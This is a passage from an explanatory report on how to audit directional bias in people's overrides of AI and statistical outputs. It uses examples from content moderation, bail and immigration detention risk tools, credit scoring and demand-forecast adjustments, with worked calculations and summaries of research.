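# Directional bias in human overrides of AI outputs and how to audit it

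## What a directional bias in overrides is, and what a log can show

Many organisations have a person check the output of an AI system or a statistical model before anyone acts on it. A planner may raise a sales forecast, a probation officer may move someone into a higher risk category, and a moderator may restore a post that a classifier blocked. Each change is an override. An override of a number, such as the sales forecast, is called an adjustment and has a size as well as a direction. Overrides have a directional bias when they move outputs further in one direction than the facts justify, for example by making forecasts too high or risk ratings too harsh. Counting the changes cannot show this bias, because reviewers who mostly raise outputs may be correcting a system whose outputs are too low.

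The EU's AI Act treats the power to override as a safeguard. Its human oversight rules, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page as of July 2026, require that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The rules also cover the risk that overseers rely too heavily on the system, but not the direction of overrides.

Much of the long-run evidence on that question comes from simple tools. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the field and concludes that most of the risk instruments criminal justice agencies use appear to rest on classical statistics rather than machine learning.

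### Outputs, reviewers and logs

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe how a tool's prediction relates to a judge's decision. The tool computes a prediction from recorded facts, such as age, charges and prior record. The judge sees those facts too, along with others that the tool lacks, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo. Fatigue and a defendant's demeanour add noise. The judge then makes the final decision, and may weigh aims other than prediction, such as deterrence. A departure from the tool's output can come from any of these sources, and a record of only the output and the decision doesn't show which.

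Often more than one person can override a tool's recommendation. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions in the United States, most of them in Virginia. There, a pretrial officer scores a defendant on a points-based tool, the points give a risk level, and a fixed table combines that level with the type of charge to recommend release or detention. The officer can enter a different recommendation with a written justification. A judge then decides, and can depart from the tool's recommendation, the officer's or both. An override rate for such a system is hard to interpret unless you know whose overrides it counts.

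An override log records each AI output, the reviewer's final decision and the circumstances. It has to include the cases that reviewers left unchanged, because overrides alone aren't enough to calculate a rate. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, a draft standard for recording work that people share with AI agents, Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) say an override entry should include the original output, the exact change, the result, the reviewer, the reason, descriptive tags, the policies that applied and the time. An optional flag shows whether the reviewer refined how a decision was expressed or replaced it with a different one. This distinction matters for measuring direction because a moderator who softens the wording of a removal notice has edited the AI's output without making the decision more lenient.

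A log should also show which outputs a person examined. Shahid and colleagues describe an example policy that sends outputs with confidence below 0.70 to full review, spot-checks those between 0.70 and 0.85, and skips or samples most of the rest. Reviewers under such a policy mainly see the outputs with the lowest confidence. Dividing their overrides by all outputs would make the override rates look much too low.

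Some overrides never appear in the log. Virginia's guidelines tell officers not to override more than 15% of recommendations, and Riley describes written explanations to the court as one way around that limit. One officer told Riley about changing the answers on employment and drug history for borderline defendants to see whether the recommendation changed. If the officer keeps the new answers, the recommendation matches the decision, so the log records no override.

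### Direction, rates and bias

An auditor has to define what each direction means before counting overrides. For example, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, sorts overrides of credit-scoring systems by direction in its *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024, with text dating from 2007). A low-side override approves an applicant who fails the system's criteria, and a high-side override declines an applicant whom the system would have approved. The labels describe where the applicant stood, so the low-side override is the lenient one, and anyone who reads "low" as "stricter" will get every sign wrong. "Cautious" is also ambiguous, because in child protection, caution about harm to the child can mean harshness towards the family.

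With the scale fixed, a lean is a tendency of overrides to go more one way than the other, justified or not. The basic measure of it is a rate for each direction:

*Directional override rate = overrides in one direction ÷ outputs that reviewers could have moved in that direction*

An invented example shows why the denominator matters. An AI moderates 10,000 posts, allowing 9,000 and blocking 1,000, and reviewers examine all of them. They change 270 posts from allow to block, the cautious direction here, and 150 from block to allow, the permissive direction.

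| Direction | Outputs that could move this way | Overrides | Share of all overrides | Directional override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards caution | 9,000 | 270 | 64% | 3% |
| Towards permissiveness | 1,000 | 150 | 36% | 15% |

These reviewers look cautious if we count their overrides, but permissive if we compare rates, since they overturned 15% of the AI's blocks and only 3% of its allows. The counts mislead because the AI allowed nine posts in ten, and overturning an allow is always a change towards caution. If the reviewers had overturned allows and blocks at the same overall rate of 4.2%, they would have made 378 changes towards caution and 42 towards permissiveness. The cautious share would then have been 90%, well above the 64% in the table.

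The rates remove that imbalance but still leave the main question open. Overturning 15% of blocks is far too much if 2% of the blocks were mistakes, and far too little if 30% were. What the log lacks is how often the AI was wrong each way. Directional bias is the net movement that reviewers made minus the net movement that would have been correct. The reviewers made a net movement of 270 − 150 = 120 posts towards caution, so:

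*Directional bias = 120 − (posts the AI wrongly allowed − posts the AI wrongly blocked)*

If the wrongly allowed posts outnumber the wrongly blocked ones by exactly 120, the bias is zero. A wider gap means the reviewers ended up too permissive, and a narrower one means they ended up too cautious. A blind re-review, in which new judges see neither the AI's output nor the first reviewer's decision, can supply the two missing numbers. The worked audit later in this report uses this method.

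For adjustments, the same subtraction applies to averages. Suppose a model forecasts sales of 100, a planner raises the forecast to 110, and sales come to 104. The planner moved the forecast by +10 and the correct movement was +4, so the bias is +6, which is the error of the final forecast. A planner who left the forecast at 100 would have a bias of −4, all of it from the model's error. An audit should therefore report the lean next to the bias, so that readers can distinguish a reviewer who adjusted too far from one who failed to adjust.

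A bias of zero also doesn't prove skill, meaning the ability to tell cases apart. If the AI wrongly allowed 120 posts and wrongly blocked none, reviewers who blocked 120 harmless posts and missed all the harmful ones would still have a bias of zero.

### One-way logs, floors and ceilings

In the moderation example, reviewers could move outputs in either direction and the log recorded both, so it is a two-way log. Many logs are one-way. When hospital software raises alerts that clinicians can accept or dismiss, every override is a dismissal by design, and an alert the software failed to raise leaves no entry. Experts can still grade whether the dismissals were right, but the log cannot show whether the same clinicians would have been as quick to add a missing alert.

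Even when officers can override a rating in either direction, they can move it only one way at the ends of the scale. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) tabulated changes to a points-based reoffending score in US federal probation, which sorts people into four levels from low to high. All 12,766 overrides of a low rating went up and all 33 overrides of a high rating went down, because no other move was possible. Because of these floor and ceiling effects, the informative cases are at the two middle levels, where officers could move a rating either way. More than 98% of overrides there went up, so the floor does not explain the upward lean in that log. The ceiling also hides how far officers would have raised some ratings. They could raise a moderate rating by only one level, and Cohen and colleagues note that nobody knows how many would have gone further had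 a level above "high" existed.

The direction of overrides can also depend on what the system recommended. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an experiment where an algorithm recommended a price of either 1 or 4. Participants went above the low recommendation in 32% to 43% of cases, depending on the stage of the experiment, by an average of 1.66. When they went below the high recommendation, the average cut was 2.21. With the same habits, overrides would shift from leaning upward to leaning downward if a month of low recommendations were followed by a month of high ones. It is therefore safer to tabulate direction separately for each level of output than to pool all levels.

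### Four explanations of a lean

If reviewers restore blocked posts far more readily than they block allowed ones, as in the example, the AI may be blocking too much and the reviewers may be correcting it. People can correct an algorithm's errors under real working conditions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites research on a child-welfare hotline where workers were less likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation when the risk score they saw was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

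The reviewers may instead hold information that the AI lacks. For example, a moderator may have seen a conversation, which the classifier never received, showing that a post quotes a slur to criticise it. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024) describes credit overrides as a way to bring in information that the scoring system does not consider. It still tells examiners to expect banks to use overrides sparingly where the score predicts losses well.

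Overrides can also lean in one direction because one kind of error does more harm than its opposite. It matters who would bear that harm. Some of the officers Riley interviewed recommended detention for drug users because they feared for the defendants' own safety, which the tool's definition of risk does not cover. Another officer opposed bond in rape cases so that a later crime could not "come back on" the pretrial agency. Both motives favour detention, but the second concerns the agency's exposure to blame rather than anyone's safety.

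Finally, the reviewers may misjudge. This explanation is the hardest to establish from decisions alone. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) shows that some mix of preferences and private information can account for any pattern of choices if every feature of a case might affect what the decision maker values, or if the unobserved outcomes could have taken any value. Testing for misjudgment therefore requires further assumptions. For instance, a researcher might assume that a defendant's record of pretrial misconduct affects a judge's estimate of risk but not how much the judge minds a missed court date, and then use other evidence to put limits on the unobserved outcomes.

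Knowing the correct answers can rule out some explanations for overrides that lean in one direction, but not all of them. When reviewers fix the AI's errors or make good use of better information, their overrides produce roughly the correct net shift, so their measured bias is near zero. This holds only if whoever sets the correct answers has the information the reviewers had. Bias remains both when reviewers misjudge cases and when they treat one kind of error as worse than the other, and telling these apart takes evidence about what the reviewers were trying to avoid.

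### Over-reliance, distrust and inconsistency

Most research on people's responses to algorithms has studied how much they rely on them. Lee and colleagues summarise the main terms. Algorithm aversion means discounting an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it err, even when it still outperforms the human alternative. Algorithm appreciation is lay people's tendency to give advice more weight when it comes from an algorithm than when the same advice comes from a person. Automation bias means deferring to a system and so letting errors through, even when the reviewer has the information to catch them. None of these terms implies that a reviewer's decisions favour a particular direction. A reviewer who distrusts the AI may override it often but equally in each direction, while one who defers to it passes on its errors in any direction.

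*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on generative models in software work, proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate to check how much operators rely on the machine. This check is useful because an operator who never overrides a machine known to err is not reviewing its outputs, but it cannot detect directional bias. In the moderation example, an override rate of 4.2% would match an AI error rate of 4.2% even if all 420 errors were wrongly allowed posts and all 150 restored posts should have stayed blocked.

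Random inconsistency is different from directional bias. Two moderators may decide the same post differently, and so may one moderator on two different days. When reviewers adjust a number on an open-ended scale, these differences roughly cancel out over many cases. They would not cancel out in the moderation log, because the AI allowed more posts than it blocked. Reviewers who flipped 4.2% of its decisions at random would add a net 336 blocks, even with no inclination towards blocking. If reviewers override allow and block decisions at equal rates, that is a warning that this may be happening.

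### The standard of truth in each kind of record

Whether an audit can measure bias, and not just lean, depends on where the correct answers come from. Sometimes there is no agreed answer. Lee and colleagues make this point about selective college admissions, where officers weigh several competing aims. An audit there could measure a lean but couldn't show that it was a bias. Other records provide a firmer basis for judging which answers were correct, to varying degrees.

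| Kind of record | Standard of truth | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast adjustments | The actual figure, such as units sold | Few; every outcome becomes known |
| Probation and parole risk ratings | Rearrest within a set period | The override changes supervision, which can change the outcome |
| Bail and child protection decisions | Missed court dates, rearrest or later harm | Some outcomes are visible only for cases decided one way |
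| Clinical alerts and readings | Grading by experts | Experts can disagree, and alert logs are often one-way |
| Content moderation appeals | A second decision on the same post | Complainants choose which cases get one |
| Experiments that vary the AI's output | Answers or variations that researchers fix in advance | Test conditions can differ from daily work |

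## Why reviewers might lean one way: theory and two policy changes

Suppose a reviewer must either flag a case as harmful or clear it, and has an estimate *p* of the probability that it is harmful. Let C1 be the cost of wrongly clearing a harmful case and C2 the cost of wrongly flagging a harmless one. Clearing the case costs *p* × C1 on average, and flagging it costs (1 − *p*) × C2. Flagging is cheaper when the first amount exceeds the second, which rearranges to:

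*Flag when p > C2 ÷ (C1 + C2)*

The right-hand side is the reviewer's threshold. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If wrongly clearing a case is four times as bad, it falls to 1 ÷ (4 + 1), or 20%.

### When reviewer and designer weigh errors differently

Now suppose that a designer who regards the two errors as equally bad builds a system that flags cases above 50%, while the reviewer uses a threshold of 20%. Both see the same probabilities. In an invented batch of 1,000 cases, they would decide as follows:

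| Probability of harm | Cases | System's output | Reviewer's decision | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | Clear | Clear | None |
| 30% | 250 | Clear | Flag | 250 towards flagging |
| 70% | 150 | Flag | Flag | None |

Every override must go towards flagging, because any probability above 50% is also above 20%. If the designer and the reviewer swapped thresholds, every override would go towards clearing.

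Neither the reviewer nor the designer has misjudged a case. They disagree about 250 cases, of which 75 are harmful and 175 are harmless. The reviewer gives a weight of 4 to clearing a harmful case and 1 to flagging a harmless one, so clearing all 250 would give a weighted error of 300, and flagging them all would give 175. The designer gives both errors a weight of 1, so clearing them all would give 75 and flagging them all 175. The reviewer therefore prefers to flag them and the designer to clear them. The overrides still produce a directional bias. The system wrongly cleared 135 cases and wrongly flagged 45, so correcting its errors would have moved a net 90 cases towards flagging. The reviewer moved 250, a bias of 160. An auditor who measured that bias would have found a disagreement about how to weigh the two errors, which more training in spotting harmful cases would not settle.

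Real logs are messier, because reviewers' extra information will lead them to clear some cases that the system flagged. How much a reviewer minds a given kind of error can also vary from case to case. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, give the example of a hiring manager who prefers applicants they get along with. That manager might override the company's algorithm in both directions, hiring some people it rejected and rejecting some it recommended.

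If the log records the system's score, an auditor can still look for a sign of different thresholds. If the thresholds differ, overrides should be concentrated at scores between them, here 20% to 50%, and rare below that range.

### Separating threshold from skill

Signal detection theory describes a reviewer with two numbers, one for skill and one for the threshold for flagging a case. It assumes that each case gives the reviewer an impression of some strength, and that harmful cases give stronger impressions on average than harmless ones, with some overlap. Skill, *d′*, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The threshold, called the criterion or *c*, is measured from the midpoint between those averages, and a negative value means that the reviewer flags readily.

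To calculate both, an auditor needs the share of harmful cases that the reviewer flagged (the hit rate) and the share of harmless cases that the reviewer flagged (the false-alarm rate). The function *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve:

*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

*c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]*

A reviewer who flags 84% of harmful cases and 16% of harmless ones has a *d′* of about 2 and a *c* of about 0. Another who flags 98% and 50% has the same skill but leans towards flagging, with a *c* of about −1. A third who flags 69% and 31% has no lean but less skill, with a *d′* of about 1.

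The two numbers are separate in the arithmetic, but skill can affect where a sensible reviewer puts the threshold. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied radiologists' own pneumonia diagnoses, not overrides of an AI, using 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration. Patients' X-rays were assigned to radiologists almost at random, so differences in results came mostly from the radiologists, not their patients. The researchers counted a miss when a patient left without a pneumonia diagnosis and received one within the next 10 days.

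Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases. If radiologists differed only in their thresholds, those who diagnosed it more often would miss fewer. A radiologist who diagnoses more patients than a colleague with similar patients, and also misses more cases, must be worse at telling the sick from the healthy.

In the researchers' model, the average radiologist treats a miss as 6.71 times as bad as a false alarm. By the formula above, such a radiologist should diagnose pneumonia whenever its probability exceeds about 13%. An invented example shows why less skilled readers would then diagnose more. Take 100 patients, 20 of whom have pneumonia:

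- A skilled reader can sort them into 80 patients with a 5% chance of pneumonia and 20 with an 80% chance. Only the second group is above 13%, so this reader diagnoses 20 people.
- A less skilled reader can sort them only into 80 patients with a 15% chance and 20 with a 40% chance. Both groups are above 13%, so this reader diagnoses all 100.

The two readers have the same costs, and both act sensibly on what they can see. A reviewer who leans towards flagging therefore doesn't necessarily prefer caution. Chan and colleagues estimate that giving all radiologists the same skill would reduce the variation in their diagnosis rates by 39% and in their miss rates by 78%. Giving them all the same preferences would reduce the variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and not significantly change the variation in miss rates. They also warn that forcing all radiologists to the same diagnosis rate could do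 harm, since a less skilled reader may have good reason to diagnose more.

Low skill does not always lead to more diagnoses. If only 5% of patients had pneumonia, a reader with no skill would give every patient a 5% chance of having it, which is below the threshold, and diagnose nobody. Among the radiologists in the study, though, less skilled readers mostly diagnosed more often. *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* reports a similar pattern among six examiners looking for malignancy in a salivary gland. The two with the lowest *d′* (0.97 and 0.83, against 2.52 for the best) were the only two who leaned towards calling malignancy. With six examiners, that could easily be chance.

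### Blame for departing from a recommendation

How bad a mistake is for the reviewer may also depend on what the system recommended. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a reviewer for whom a mistake is worse if it went against the recommendation. One reason they give is that departing from the recommendation may bring an audit or public criticism. Another is that people may treat the recommendation as a reference point and feel losses relative to it more strongly than gains.

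Let B1 be the extra cost to the reviewer of clearing a harmful case that the system flagged, and B2 the extra cost of flagging a harmless case that it cleared. The reviewer now has two thresholds:

*After a "flag" recommendation: flag when p > C2 ÷ (C1 + B1 + C2)*

*After a "clear" recommendation: flag when p > (C2 + B2) ÷ (C1 + C2 + B2)*

With C1 = 4 and C2 = 1, the threshold without blame was 20%. If B1 is 5 and B2 is 1, the threshold drops to 10% after a "flag" recommendation and rises to 33% after a "clear" one, so the reviewer overrides a flag only when the risk is below 10% and a clear only when it is above 33%. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that making these penalties larger never reduces agreement with the recommendation. With very large penalties, reviewers depart from it only when they are almost certain. Their private knowledge then goes largely unused, and in some settings the decisions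 are worse than with no recommendation.

Blame thus suppresses overrides in both directions, and produces a lean if it suppresses one direction more than the other. Suppose a wrongly cleared case makes the news but nobody hears about a wrongly flagged one, so that B1 is large and B2 is close to zero. Reviewers will leave the system's flags alone and override its clears as often as before. The log will lean towards flagging only because overrides towards clearing are missing.

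A reviewer's agreement with a recommendation doesn't show that blame influenced the decision, because the recommendation may also have given the reviewer information about the case. Separating the two effects requires changing the recommendation while leaving that information unchanged.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Kentucky made almost exactly that change on June 8, 2011, when a new law began recommending release without money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk. The law added no recommendation for high-risk defendants and left the way defendants were scored unchanged. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. Pretrial officers scored defendants with a checklist that predicted whether they would miss court or be rearrested. Scores of 0 to 5 points counted as low risk, 6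 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The officer phoned a judge, who could hear the risk level but not the points, and the judge set bail within minutes. Judges could override the new recommendation by giving a short spoken reason, such as "flight risk".

If recommendations matter only as information, the new law should have changed nothing, because a judge who already knew a defendant's risk level learned nothing more from a recommendation that followed automatically from it. If recommendations shift blame, lenient decisions should have become more common at low and moderate risk but not at high risk. In Albright's version of the blame theory, a recommendation reduces the blame for mistakes that follow it, whereas in McLaughlin and Spiess's version it increases the blame for mistakes that go against it. In both versions, the judge needs a higher risk than before to justify money bail.

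Albright tested these predictions in two ways. The first was a difference-in-differences design that used high-risk cases as a comparison group to remove any change that affected all defendants. Relative to that group, the share of lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points from 31%, an increase of about 50%.

The second design used only cases near the cutoff between scores of 13 and 14. After the law took effect, defendants just below the cutoff received lenient bail 12.7 percentage points more often than those just above it. Some of that gap had other causes. Judges heard "moderate" for defendants below the cutoff and "high" for those above it, and defendants just above it were more likely to have a prior felony conviction. Those differences also existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the earlier gap from the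 later one leaves an effect of 6.2 percentage points, or about 40% of the 16% lenient bail rate among defendants with a score of 14.

The law also made it compulsory to discuss the risk level, which had been optional, so part of the change in decisions may have come from judges hearing it for the first time. To estimate how many already used the levels, Albright measured the jump in lenient decisions at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changed but the recommendation did not. The jump was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% puts the effect of the recommendation itself between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30% to 40% for marginal cases. Albright also checked people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. A judge could learn little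 about them from a "low risk" label, yet lenient decisions still rose by about 15 points, from 66%.

These results are strong evidence against a pure information account but weaker evidence for blame in particular, since a judge who deferred to the legislature's wishes would also have become more lenient. Albright's direct evidence on blame is anecdotal, such as reports of New York judges saying in court that the law had forced them to release people. The period before the law also lasted less than three months, so the estimate of the earlier 6.5-point gap is imprecise.

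Kentucky also shows how an override log can mislead. Before the new law took effect in June 2011, judges had no recommendation to override. Albright estimates that they still set money bail for more than half of low- and moderate-risk defendants afterwards. Each of those decisions was a harsh override. Lenient overrides were impossible because high-risk cases had no recommendation. A log that started with the new law would therefore have contained only harsh overrides, even though judges were becoming more lenient at the time.

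### Immigration detention

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) made a change in the opposite direction on June 5, 2017, when it removed the release recommendation from its scoring tool. Until then, the tool could recommend that officers release a person, detain them or refer the case to a supervisor. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compares decisions before and after that date and finds that releases fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%. Officers overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to reverse those overrides.

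The size of the fall fits Albright's finding that recommendations have large effects, but the cause is harder to isolate. ICE changed how the tool scored flight risk at the same time, and Hausman could not separate the effect of that change from the effect of losing the release recommendation. ICE also cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds. Unlike Kentucky's independent judges, ICE officers answer to superiors, and they had good reason to think that those superiors wanted more detention. Defense One (2018) quoted the Department of Homeland Security as saying that it had removed the recommendation in order to bring ICE's processes into line with an executive order on immigration enforcement.

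Supervisors' decisions had also begun to shift before the software changed. Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, examined records from ICE's New York City office. Among people whom the tool rated a low risk to public safety, the override rate rose from about 15% in February 2017 to almost 40% in May. It fell quickly in June because the new version stopped recommending release, which was the recommendation supervisors had been rejecting, and not because supervisors had become more lenient. Decisions became harsher even as the override rate fell.

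Hausman found that, before the change, officers overrode well over half of release recommendations and almost no detention recommendations. A large penalty for releasing someone against the tool's advice would produce that pattern, but so would a belief that wrongful release is far worse than needless detention.

### Visible errors, effort, optimism and incentives

Reviewers may lean away from the kind of error that other people can see. In Albright's model, a judge's reputation suffers when someone released without money bail commits a crime or misses court, but nobody can find out whether a detained defendant would have done the same. Koulish and Calvo (2019) similarly argue in *The Human Factor* that ICE officers may fear a public outcry over a wrongful release. In 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, staff disagreed with the tool's low-risk ratings more often than with its high-risk ones.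 They also disagreed more with low ratings of public-safety risk than with low ratings of flight risk. A mistake about safety is more likely to make the news, but it is also more likely to hurt someone, so concern about real harm would produce the same pattern.

Comparing overrides before and after a publicised mistake elsewhere gives a sharper test, because the mistake increases scrutiny without changing the risk in the next case. If visibility is driving the lean, cautious overrides should jump after the mistake among cases with the same scores as before. Albright cites research in which judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. But an auditor would have to rule out the effects of other events. ICE officers' rate of disagreement with the tool rose from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 election approached, a rise that Koulish and Calvo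 attribute to politics.

The software itself can create a lean if overriding the AI in one direction takes a click and overriding it in the other takes a form. For example, the reviewer with costs of 4 and 1 might have to fill out a form to clear a flagged case, at a further cost of 0.5 in time and trouble. Clearing the case saves 1 − 5*p* on average before counting the form, so it is worth the form only when the risk is below 10%. A blame penalty of 5 produced the same threshold, so the decisions would look identical.

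Other data in the log could help distinguish effort from blame as the cause. If effort is the cause, overrides that need the form should become rarer when reviewers are busy and increase as soon as the organisation shortens the form. If blame is the cause, overrides should depend less on workload and more on whether superiors can trace a decision to the person who made it. ICE staff had to explain a disagreement in writing in either direction, so the paperwork alone cannot explain why they rejected low ratings more readily. A required explanation may also take less work than the rules suggest. According to HSToday's summary of an inspector general's report, ICE released 3% of the 339,478 people whom the tool recommended detaining in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. In a sample of 266 of those releases, 190 lacked a sufficient justification.

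Optimism biases the estimate rather than the threshold. A planner who expects too much demand will raise sales forecasts even if ordering too much and ordering too little cost the firm the same. To distinguish optimism from guarding against empty shelves, the log needs separate fields for the planner's best estimate of sales and the quantity the firm decides to order. An optimistic planner's estimates will be too high on average. If the planner is guarding against empty shelves, the estimates should be about right and the orders deliberately larger.

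Sales incentives can push forecasts up or down, depending on what the firm rewards. Salespeople who earn a bonus for beating the forecast have a reason to lower it, while those who want plenty of stock to sell have a reason to raise it. If incentives cause the lean, it should change when the pay plan changes, and colleagues who adjust the same products without a bonus at stake should not show it. If optimism is the cause, the lean would persist under the new plan.

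## Forecast adjustments: records in which every outcome becomes known

A company that forecasts demand usually stores three numbers for each product: the software's forecast, the final forecast after planners adjusted it, and the quantity sold. The company learns the quantity sold whether planners raised the forecast, lowered it or left it alone. An auditor can therefore compare what the planners did with the correct adjustment for every forecast, which makes directional bias easier to measure directly here than in any other kind of override log.

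The record still has two flaws. First, if a shop stocks 100 units and sells out, the log shows sales of 100 even if customers wanted 130, so a forecast of 100 looks perfect when it was too low. Sell-outs therefore make cuts look more accurate than they were, and an auditor should exclude those periods. Second, forecasts cannot fall below zero but can rise without limit, so raises tend to be larger than cuts even when planners have no upward bias.

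### Raises and cuts at four companies

For *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies: a drug maker, a food manufacturer, a maker of household cleaning products and a retailer. The companies' software used simple statistical methods to extrapolate from past sales. At regular meetings, staff from forecasting, marketing, sales and production compared the system forecasts with promotion plans, weather forecasts and stock information, then agreed on the final forecasts.

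The manufacturers adjusted between 61% and 92% of their forecasts. The retailer adjusted only 8% of forecasts in one product group and 14% in the other. Most of the 60,000 forecasts are therefore retail forecasts that nobody changed, and the evidence on overrides comes from about 12,900 adjustments. An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), breaks them down by direction:

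| | Manufacturers, raises | Manufacturers, cuts | Retailer, raises | Retailer, cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of adjustments | 4,013 | 3,392 | 3,049 | 2,409 |
| Median size, as a share of the system forecast | 20% | 14% | 33% | 27% |
| Moved in the wrong direction | 34% | 28% | 51% | 21% |
| Median error before adjustment | 9.8% too low | 14.0% too high | 0.0% | 22.3% too high |
| Median error after adjustment | 9.4% too high | 2.2% too low | 39.2% too high | 3.6% too low |
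| Average size of error, before → after | 29.1% → 39.6% | 46.9% → 26.6% | 32.1% → 64.9% | 40.9% → 28.5% |

By count, the manufacturers' planners leaned upwards only slightly. They raised 38% of all forecasts and cut 32%.

Raises and cuts differed more clearly in their errors. The manufacturers' planners were good at picking which forecasts to change. When they raised a forecast, the software's figure had typically been about 10% too low, and theirs was about 9% too high, so the raises were roughly twice as large as they should have been. When they cut a forecast, the software's figure had been 14% too high, and theirs was close to actual sales.

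### Wrong-sided adjustments

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, give an example of the most damaging kind of change. The software forecasts 600 units, a planner raises the forecast to 650, and sales come to 580. The raise was wrong-sided, because the forecast was already too high, and it increased the error from 20 units to 70. A wrong-sided adjustment always increases the error, while one in the right direction does so only if it overshoots by more than the original error.

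When the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast, they moved it in the wrong direction more than a third of the time. If the software's forecasts are as likely to be too high as too low, choosing directions at random would be wrong about half the time, so these planners did have useful information. The retailer's planners did no better than chance when they raised a forecast.

Larger adjustments were more often in the right direction. Fildes and colleagues split the adjustments at the median size and found that the manufacturers' planners chose the right direction for 74% of large raises but only 55% of small ones, and for 79% of large cuts but only 63% of small ones. A planner probably needs a good reason to risk a big change, whereas a small one may be a tweak. Yet cancelling the smallest half of the adjustments did not help in the researchers' tests, because a few very large mistakes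 caused most of the harm to raised forecasts.

At the manufacturers, 33% of the adjustments made in the month after a wrong-sided one were also wrong-sided, and among raises the figure was 43%. Such repeats should be rare if planners were right about the direction but wrong about the month, for instance because a promotion took longer than expected to lift sales.

The planners' upward and downward adjustments together reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Fildes and Goodwin estimated that the reduction would have been more than 20 points if the manufacturers had allowed only downward adjustments.

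That comparison seems to overstate the gain, because the two averages appear to cover different forecasts. In the table, cuts reduced the error by an average of 20.3 points across 3,392 forecasts, and raises increased it by an average of 10.5 points across 4,013. Together, the adjustments reduced the error by an average of 3.6 points across all 7,405 forecasts. Without the raises, the average reduction across the same 7,405 forecasts would have been 9.3 points (20.3 × 3,392 ÷ 7,405). Banning raises would still have more than doubled the benefit of adjusting, provided planners had kept making the same cuts.

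### Forecast value added and percentage errors

Companies often assess planners by forecast value added, which measures how much each step of the process reduces error. *FVA A Reality Check* (2013) gives an example where a naive forecast has an average error of 50%, the statistical forecast 40% and the final forecast 42%. The software reduced the error by 10 percentage points, and the planners' adjustments then increased it by 2. A single figure for all adjustments can hide a directional bias, as the manufacturers' 3.6 points did, so an auditor should calculate forecast value added separately for raises and cuts.

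Percentage errors also treat the two directions unequally. A forecast of 200 against sales of 100 has an error of 100%, while a forecast of 100 against sales of 200 has an error of 50%, although both miss by 100 units. The error cannot exceed 100% when a forecast is too low, but it has no limit when a forecast is too high. Raises can therefore look worse than cuts that are equally mistaken. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, argue that many existing error measures are unsuitable for judging adjustments.

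The manufacturers' upward adjustments increased the average error from 29.1% to 39.6% but reduced the median error from 20.2% to 17.6%. The typical raised forecast became slightly more accurate, while a minority became far less accurate. The median raised forecast was also too high, so the evidence of an upward bias doesn't depend on the average.

### How general the pattern is

Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies in a common framework. They confirmed that raises were more likely to make forecasts worse, and that cuts, particularly large ones, typically improved them. They found only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information that the software lacked. Planners seemed instead to respond to irrelevant or less informative cues.

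Adjustments reduced bias and improved accuracy for just over half of the products, but the results varied widely between datasets. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) cites a 2023 version of the reanalysis as showing that planners raised more than 56% of forecasts. It also cites ranges, presumably shares of products, of 37.5% to 77.5% for improvements in bias and 16.5% to 84.4% for improvements in forecast value added. With that much variation, a company can't assume that its planners share the average bias.

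Another large set of records comes from a drug company headquartered in the Netherlands. Its software forecast sales from past sales alone, and experts in local offices then entered their own figures. In *Properties of expert adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts*, Franses and Legerstee (2009) found that the experts adjusted forecasts frequently, tended to adjust them upwards and were largely predictable in how they did so. In *What drives the quality of expert SKU-level sales forecasts*, they report that experts changed about 90% of the forecasts and that the average upward tendency was slight. The size of an adjustment depended about three times as much on the expert's past adjustments as on the software's past errors, which looks more like habit than a response to news.

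In *Do experts' adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts improve forecast quality?*, Franses and Legerstee (2010) concluded that the experts' adjusted forecasts were at best as accurate as the software's and more often worse, because the experts gave their own contribution too much weight.

### Measuring the size of moves with a regression

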